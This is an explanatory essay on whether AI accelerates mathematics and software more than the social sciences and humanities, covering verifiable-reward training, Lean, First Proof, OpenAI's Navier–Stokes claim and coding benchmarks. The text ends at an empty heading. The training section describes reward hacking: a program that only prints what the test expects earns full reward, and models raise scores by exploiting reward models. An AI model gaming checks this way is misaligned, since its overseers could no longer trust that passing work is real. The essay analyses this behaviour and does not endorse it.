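# Does AI speed up mathematics and the technical sciences more than the social sciences and humanities?

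## Why AI improves fastest where answers can be checked

Large language models are programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Further training turns them into assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Researchers in many academic fields now use them, but how much they help seems to depend a good deal on the field.

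One claim is that AI speeds up mathematics, software, protein science and materials science more than economics, history, ethics or policy analysis, because developers can train a model on answers that a program or an agreed procedure can check. A second claim, which builds on the first, is that if technical fields advance faster, societies will gain new powers faster than they learn how those powers affect people.

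Uneven progress between fields is not enough to show a harmful lag. AI could triple the pace of mathematics without speeding up the study of history and still cause no such lag, because a theorem does not by itself give anyone power over anything. A harmful lag would require decision-relevant understanding to fall behind. This means knowing what a choice would do to people, and how to weigh the results, well enough to guide that choice.

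A task is checkable if someone can test its answer easily and reliably. Whatever does the testing is called a verifier. The formal sciences (mathematics, logic, statistics and theoretical computer science) are at the most checkable end of the range, because people prove or compute their results instead of observing them. A program called a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof written in a suitable language. Software is nearly as checkable because a test suite can run the code, though it covers only the cases someone thought to write down. In protein and materials science, the verifier is a measurement of how the protein or material behaves once a laboratory has made it. Economics and political science have data and some experiments, but they often ask what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A historian can check a quotation against the document in minutes,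 but people who know the period may still argue about what the document means. In ethics, logic can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but no instrument can test the premises themselves.

Every field is a mixture, of course. No verifier tells a mathematician which theorem is worth proving.

Speed is also ambiguous. It can refer to output, such as the number of papers, proofs or lines of code, or to progress, which is a gain in reliable knowledge. A field can publish twice as many papers without learning anything more. This happens most easily where checking is difficult, because refuting a weak paper there can take more work than writing it.

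### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The claim about speed rests largely on one training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists its uses as mathematics, where algebra software or proof checkers check the answers; code, which is checked by running tests; formal logic; factual questions whose answers can be checked against a database; and games, where the result is a win or a loss.

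The developer starts with a model that has already learned from text, and with a stock of problems whose answers are known. The model writes several attempts at a problem. The verifier compares each final answer with the stored one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An update rule then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Then comes the next problem, and so on for thousands of rounds. Nobody has to show the model how to solve anything. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

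$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $y$ is an attempt, $y^*$ the known answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

A popular version, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. SemiAnalysis notes that this saves memory because it doesn't need the separate "critic" model that an older method uses to predict rewards.

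Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean, which is +0.75 for a correct attempt and -0.25 for a wrong one. The usual method then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.73 and -0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and it reinforces rare successes most strongly (a single correct attempt out of eight would get +0.875 before scaling).

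Suppose one of the six wrong attempts is a program that solves nothing but prints exactly what the test expects, and the verifier accepts it. The rewards become three ones and five zeros, the mean rises to 0.375, and the bogus program gets an advantage of +0.625, the same as the two real solutions. If bogus programs are easier to produce than real ones, further training can fill the model's output with them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this the method's only failure mode, because a fixed verifier has none of the errors of a learned scorer. That is true, but this failure mode includes many kinds of error. For example, a verifier that checks only the final answer also gives full marks to a right answer reached by a bad argument, which is tolerable in a competition problem but much less so in a subject where the argument is the main thing researchers produce.

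For an essay on the causes of a war, there is no $y^*$ to put into the formula. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second model trained on many human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Training with a reward model, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as before except that it maximises predicted approval. A model can therefore raise its score by finding answers that the reward model overrates. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), which develops a stronger training method for mathematics and code, warns that such methods could worsen this problem when there is no reliable ground truth, and recommends its own method mainly for tasks with an objective check.

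### Wei's and Karpathy's versions of the idea

The best-known general statement comes from Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

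1. everyone agrees what a good solution is;
2. a check takes seconds;
3. many checks can run at once;
4. the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
5. solutions can be ranked, beyond mere pass or fail.

When these conditions hold, a model can practice many times and get a clear signal each time. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The verifier helps directly in the search for a solution, so the skill doesn't need to carry over to other problems.

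Some of Wei's examples are harder to check than to produce. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The diet is a question for natural science, so Wei's distinction does not neatly separate the sciences from the humanities. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, similarly sorts tasks by whether checking is easier than solving, and counts web search as easy to check because one can click the link. Clicking shows that the page exists, but historians and economists would mostly need to know whether it is right, which takes longer to check.

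Wei also stresses that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests.

His evidence is too weak to call this a law. He observes that most benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, benchmark results are poor evidence that progress on uncheckable tasks is slow, because few people have measured it. "Proportional" is also too strong a word, because the two quantities have no agreed scale.

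Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made much the same argument, though he has changed it over time. Willison (2026), a programmer, keeps a dated collection of Karpathy's posts. In November 2025 Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task. He asked whether a model can "practice" the task, which requires an environment that allows fresh starts, many attempts and an automatic reward. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes his summary, "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation", and adds that verification may prove harder than training the models. In December Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as the major new stage of 2025, in which models had learned habits such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

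By April 2026, Karpathy had added a condition: a task must be "verifiable", and "labs care" about it (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Coding agents had improved dramatically, he wrote, because tests give a clear reward and because businesses pay for code, so most of a lab's staff work on it. He used the two conditions to explain how a model that could restructure a 100,000-line program could also tell someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. In the same conversation, he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing one could imagine a panel of language models judging another model's answers. On that view, the divide between fields depends on how much checking costs and how good the judges are. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* mentions rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for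 all domains, and reports that nothing concrete had shipped.

### Other explanations for the gap

Once "labs care" enters the account, checking may be doing less of the work than Wei supposes.

The supply of training data may also explain why AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. Karpathy gives the example of chess, where he attributes the sharp improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add. In October 2025 he also found coding agents good at boilerplate, which is common online, but poor at nanochat, an unusual codebase of his own that they kept mistaking for something more conventional. Both kinds of code either run or fail, so verifiability cannot explain the difference. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's blog post, reports a talk in which Wei contrasted competition mathematics with translation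 from Tlingit, a rare language. The post attributes the contrast to verification, but the scarcity of Tlingit text seems at least as good an explanation.

Still, data supply cannot fully explain AI's slower progress in history or philosophy, whose practitioners have published enormous amounts of text, but without answers that a model's work can be checked against. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, the blogger shash42 argues that the sciences have a related problem. Papers state their insight at the start and leave out the failed attempts, so a model that learns to predict them learns little about how to do research.

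Commercial demand may also explain the gap between fields. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research first, because success there would speed up all the rest. The essay predicts a year or two in which public models perform well below their potential on unrelated tasks, followed by abrupt gains. If this is right, the gap is temporary and money can close it quickly. But if the gap exists because some fields lack verifiers, companies would first have to pay for a way to check answers, which may not be possible for some questions.

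Few customers pay for theorems, so commercial demand doesn't easily explain why laboratories have pursued pure mathematics. The likely reason is that its problems are well posed and its answers easy to verify, which made mathematics a popular stand-in for reasoning in general (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Developers' attention therefore depends partly on how easily answers can be checked, which makes it hard to separate the effect of attention from the effect of checkability.

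AI developers' familiarity with code also matters. They write software all day, so they can see at once when an agent's code is bad, and they know how to write a test for it. Few of them could do the same for archival research. *Slow takeoff* guesses that people's sense of AI progress depends on how closely their work resembles an AI researcher's. If so, some of the reported gap between fields may reflect the kind of work done by the people reporting it.

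The need for physical work is another possible explanation. Wei also credits faster iteration for AI progressing more quickly in the digital world than in the physical one, and shash42 points out that most science needs wet laboratories or human studies, which take longer to produce results. If this is the main reason, philosophy and much of history should move faster than materials science because they need little equipment, whereas the checkability explanation would imply the reverse.

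An observation by Karpathy helps distinguish between these accounts, though it is only one programmer's impression. He says the agents' code works but is often bloated and brittle, and he could not get a model to simplify a small program as far as he wanted. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Commercial demand and developers' familiarity are much the same for working code as for elegant code, and the main difference is that it is easier to check whether code works than whether it is elegant.

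### Whether the training carries over to other subjects

Improvement in mathematics often doesn't carry over to other subjects, which makes the unevenness matter more. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models with extra training in reasoning, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer the gains to other areas. The training method seemed to make the difference. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

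Because those models differed in many other ways, the team also trained one 14-billion-parameter model by each method on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning raised its average in mathematics from 27.7 to 53.8. It also raised the model's average on non-reasoning tests, which covered conversation, instruction-following and common sense, from 45.7 to 53.2. Of the two imitation-trained versions, the one that did better in mathematics fell to 21.1 on those non-reasoning tests. More than half of the rise to 53.2 came from a single test of conversational questions, on which the original model had scored only 10, and instruction-following barely improved (69.2 to 70.0).

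In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on 5,000 prompts at a time. They varied the kind of prompt and whether a verifier or a reward model scored the answers.

| Training prompts and scorer | Mathematics (MATH500) | Hard competition mathematics (AIME) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
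| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier carried over almost completely to code, although the prompts contained hardly any programming. It carried over only partly to open-ended chat. More checkable data did not help. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored just 30.3 on the chat test.

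The last row shows, surprisingly, that a reward model that never saw a correct answer produced nearly the same gains in mathematics and code as the verifier, and fell behind mainly on the hardest competition problems. This fits poorly with a strict reading of Wei's law. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode something about correctness. It is also possible that such short training mostly draws out abilities the model already had, since most of the gain on checkable tasks came within the first 1,000 prompts. Either way, a result on a model this small is weak evidence of how much a verifier can improve the largest ones.

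The chat scores also need care because another language model awarded them. They measure which answers a model rates highly, and a highly rated answer about the minimum wage may still be wrong. Longer answers and heavier formatting do not explain the gap, since chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a second chat test that discounts both. The questions from many subjects included small shares of economics and history, but each had a reference answer to match, and such questions are the part of those subjects that most resembles mathematics. Neither team gave its models a dedicated test in a social science or the humanities, so the results do not show whether practice on proofs makes a model better at judging what caused a rise in unemployment.

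## AI in mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Training AI on checkable answers should be most likely to work in mathematics, and the results of 2026 mostly fit that expectation. In February, the best public AI systems could prove only a few of the research-level statements that mathematicians set them. By October, they could prove nearly all of a similar set, and OpenAI had claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems, including one of the most famous. But outsiders have checked some of these results much more closely than others, and many mathematicians say they have learned little from them.

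### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and skip steps that a colleague can fill in. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs and requires every step to be justified. The most important one here is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first writes the statement: for all whole numbers $a$ and $b$, if $a$ is even and $b$ is even, then $a+b$ is even. Lean's library defines $n$ as even if some number $r$ satisfies $n = r + r$, so the two assumptions give numbers $k$ and $m$ with $a = k + k$ and $b = m + m$. Lean then shows the remaining goal, which is to find an $r$ with $a + b = r + r$. The user proposes $k + m$. This leaves the equation $(k+k)+(m+m) = (k+m)+(k+m)$, which a built-in algebra command can prove.

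Such commands, known as tactics, can be long and complicated, and some may contain bugs, but Lean doesn't depend on them being right. Every tactic has to produce a full record of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel rejects the record if any step breaks the rules. A reader who trusts the kernel and the standard axioms can accept the proof without reading it, but still has to read the statement being proved.

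As a verifier, Lean improves on an answer key because it checks the whole argument, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning fails.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, using feedback from Lean. A neural network took the current state of a proof (the known assumptions and the remaining goals) as input and proposed tactics. Lean ran each tactic and returned either an error or a new state. This produced a tree of partial proofs, and the network also estimated which branches were closest to completion so the search could focus on them. When a branch had no goals left, Lean had verified a complete proof, and training made the choices that led to it more likely. The improved network could then prove harder statements, which gave it more proofs to learn from.

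People have written too little mathematics in Lean to train a system this way, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which produced tens of millions of formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement and could learn from a valid proof even if the statement was mistranslated. Mistranslation matters a great deal when someone wants the answer to a particular question, because the proof may answer a different one.

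For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. On the hard problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on them until it could solve the original.

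A year later, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level with 35 points, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean, so it needed no formal translation, but people had to read the proofs to check whether they were correct.

### First Proof

Olympiad problems resemble thousands of others online, so a model that solves one may be reproducing a similar solution from its training data. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, set up a test called First Proof to rule this out. They took ten questions from their own unpublished research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They published the questions on 6 February and kept the answers encrypted until the 13th, according to the Greek newspaper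 Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported that none of the organisers had ties to AI companies.

In the organisers' own trials, systems including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and announced that five, then six, of its answers were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Human experts had worked alongside the models, which makes it hard to say whether OpenAI kept to the rule against human mathematical ideas. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as admitting that the method left "a lot to be desired". Nobody formally validated the February results, as Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* points out, so the count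 of six is OpenAI's own estimate.

The organisers ran the June round themselves. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three harnesses from academic groups. A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, without human help. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two of them read each answer, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web (*Algorytmy wyłożyły się na zadaniach od matematyków. Nasz mózg wciąż wygrywa*, 2026).

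For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially correct or needed only small repairs. One of these proofs, on stochastic equations, used a different approach from the human proof. No system made real progress on one problem in metric geometry. The graders also found answers that looked professional but skipped the step the proof depended on. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) gives the best system six or seven out of ten.

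In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the anonymised answers, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers now lost points, to encourage systems not to answer when unsure, and a harness from Anthropic left some problems unanswered. The best result came from ProofCouncil, an academic harness that, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It solved nine problems for $1,888, up from seven in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, while its predecessor had solved five for $117. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The only entrant built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) made major errors in every answer it submitted.

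This is probably the best evidence that AI can do research-level mathematics, because independent experts wrote the problems and graded the answers blind. But each round had only ten problems. A system that solves 70 per cent of such problems would get nine or more right in about 15 per cent of rounds, so the rise from seven to nine is weak evidence by itself. The rise from two in February is harder to attribute to chance, although the February trials used other systems and looser procedures.

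The test also covers only part of a mathematician's work. Human mathematicians had already chosen each question and found a fairly short answer to it. The organisers wrote in February that much of the important work in modern research is finding out what the question really is.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company claimed to have solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

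$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any external force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Engineers use these equations every day, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Statement A is that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth in unbounded space, and B is the same claim for a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that smoothness can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and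 D.

For any given flow, the first equation can be rearranged to find the force that would produce it. If the flow reaches infinite speed, the required force normally becomes infinite too, and such an example proves nothing. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals in towards a point and stretches along its axis. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel closely enough that the remaining force stays smooth.

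Because A and B exclude outside forces, a proof of C and D doesn't contradict them. A fluid with no outside force acting on it might still stay smooth for ever. This is probably why some mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*, think the result sidesteps the question most of them had in mind. The prize rules do allow such a proof. By mid-October the institute had not ruled, and OpenAI says it won't seek the prize.

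OpenAI says that about 10,000 copies of its model worked together for 88 hours to find the proof and that translating it into Lean took another 17. The problem was 90 years old, but AI may have brought the solution forward by much less than that. Hairer told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it spread, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

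Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, and the mathematicians NPR interviewed in September believed the proof was technically correct. Their opinion is informed, but it is weaker evidence than a finished review of the dense, 166-page manuscript.

### Why a machine-checked proof can miss its target

Such a review is still necessary with the Lean version, because the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check that the statement means what they intended.

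A small slip in translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so $2 - 3$ equals 0. The claim that two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero is false, but if the translator declares them to be natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that uses 2 and 3 as the example. The kernel has made no mistake, because it checked the translated statement.

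Statement C leaves much more room for mistakes. The starting flow and the force must both be smooth. The flow must fade quickly at great distances, and the force must fade with distance and over time. The proof then has to show that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A formal statement that left out one of the conditions on the force would be easier to prove, but proving it would not answer the institute's question.

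In October, according to Hindustan Times, researchers found places where OpenAI's written proof and its Lean version don't fully match, though they didn't show that the result is wrong. The newspaper doesn't describe the differences, so their importance is unclear. If the formal statement matches the written one and only the intermediate steps differ, the theorem stands, but the written paper doesn't reliably explain why it is true. If the differences affect the statement or the definitions it uses, Lean has verified a different theorem, and the claim depends on specialists checking the 166 pages by hand.

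Lean still saves people a lot of work because it checks the proof. Specialists need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it to see whether the formal theorem is the right one. But this remaining check needs people who understand the problem, and no program can do it with the same certainty.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by the same model. By mid-October it had withdrawn three and revised 14. An October article in Mint gives the total as 719, the number left after the withdrawals. The papers cover 372 open problems, which means many problems have more than one paper.

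*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's release in its first days. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so by its own count the model fully solved around 6 per cent, which is still extraordinary for questions that specialists had failed to answer. The list includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, although AI systems drew up that ranking. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, where a single object refutes a general claim. The rest are mostly general proofs, which tend to be harder to check by hand. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

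Independent confirmation has barely begun. About 42 per cent of the results come with a complete Lean proof, which anyone can recheck by running the kernel. But as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, so more than a hundred results share the weakness of the Navier–Stokes case. The others depend entirely on human readers. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it mostly reflects how much people could read in a week or so, and the number could easily rise. Repairs are normal even for good human papers at this level. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much guidance the model had.

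According to Mint, researchers have already built on the results in one or two cases, which is the best sign so far of real value. Sorting through the rest will probably take years.

### Whether solutions without understanding are enough

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". The text in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) lists 25 initial signatories, including Tao. Hindustan Times reported 24 in *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, and Mint later reported 28, perhaps because other medallists had added their names. By October more than 8,000 researchers had endorsed the declaration.

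The declaration describes a famous problem as a landmark whose solution used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study and simplify those ideas in talks and discussions, until a student could learn them from a textbook. On this view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If a company produces the answers directly and rushes to announce them, nobody isolates the new methods or properly credits the old ones, and the field loses the landmark without learning the ideas behind the solution. The medallists accept that AI could speed up real mathematical study, but they object to using open problems as a benchmark for models.

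They have a good example in the Navier–Stokes paper. James Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting but doesn't teach much as it stands. People who are learning the subject also lose out, since supervisors often choose problems for the skills students will gain by working on them. Tao says the rush is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work (Bumiller, *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*).

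Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, doesn't agree that understanding has to come first. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he writes that some mathematicians have always solved problems in order to understand, while others, including him, want to understand in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong, but he does agree that the field is in crisis.

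In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for mathematics, argues that mathematicians can use a verified theorem even if nobody yet understands its proof. They already use theorems they haven't fully digested, he says, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can completely absorb. In the same post, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing papers.

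Both sides seem to be right about different problems. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Even a proof that no human could follow would settle all of those theorems. Nobody was waiting in the same way to learn whether a fluid can break down under a specially chosen force. Buckmaster told NPR that the benefit of deeper insight into the Navier–Stokes equations would be new tools for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. If a proof is unreadable, someone still has to extract those tools from it.

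AI systems might learn to do the extracting themselves. First Proof is one of the few efforts to measure this, and its October reviewers found that citation had improved but the writing was generally weak. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. A model can use Lean to check every proof it writes, but Lean can't test whether a reader will understand the proof.

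## AI in software development

Programmers rarely have a check as strict as Lean. They can prove that a program is correct, but this usually takes far more work than writing it, so they run it and check the results. A test for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3 in return. Large projects have thousands of such tests, and a computer can often run them all in minutes. Coding agents can therefore get quick feedback on each attempt, both in training and while they work.

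Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so they often miss security holes, which tend to involve inputs the programmer never imagined. Code can also pass every test and still be too tangled for the next programmer to change safely, and no test can show whether anyone wants the program.

### Errors in the tests

The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an agent gets a real bug report or feature request and changes the code to address it. The agent succeeds if the changed code passes the project's tests.

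METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked whether the programmers who maintain software projects would accept AI-written code that passed the SWE-bench tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how inconsistent such decisions are. METR doesn't treat this result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after criticism.

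Some tests also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which it had picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce details that a faulty test requires, so a very high score may partly reflect memorisation. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

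OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and attributes them to the way such benchmarks reuse old tests. Programmers who fix a bug write tests for their own fix, and these tests can reject other fixes that work. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the bug report. Training a model on such a problem would make it less likely to write correct solutions that word the message differently.

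### How much faster programmers work

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

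This trial tested tools that are now well out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that AI slows programmers down. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (the interval runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

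METR considers even these numbers unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

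Surveys can overstate the gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI also speeds up low-value work, such as building a data dashboard in an hour instead of days when it was hardly worth building. Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

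Records of programmers' output don't depend on their impressions, which can be wrong. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined more than 30 million commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. To detect AI-written code, they collected functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written in 2018, before capable models existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the human-written functions from the AI-written ones.

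Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* estimates that AI was writing 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States by the end of 2024, up from about 5 per cent in 2022. Yet it estimates that going from no AI use to 29 per cent raised a developer's commits by only 3.6 per cent. Experienced developers accounted for all of the gain, although beginners used AI more. Errors in detecting AI-written code probably make the estimate too low, and the study didn't measure the quality of the code.

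*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains with newer tools. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. The average active developer went from writing 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, which is 2.09 times as many. On the company's measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced nothing that month, output rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

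AI may not have caused all of this, because output was rising across the whole company. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after adopting AI with that of co-workers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the estimated gain ranges from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates are not clearly different from zero. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't just split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target. But the setting was favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. In projects that began before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

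### From lines of code to finished software

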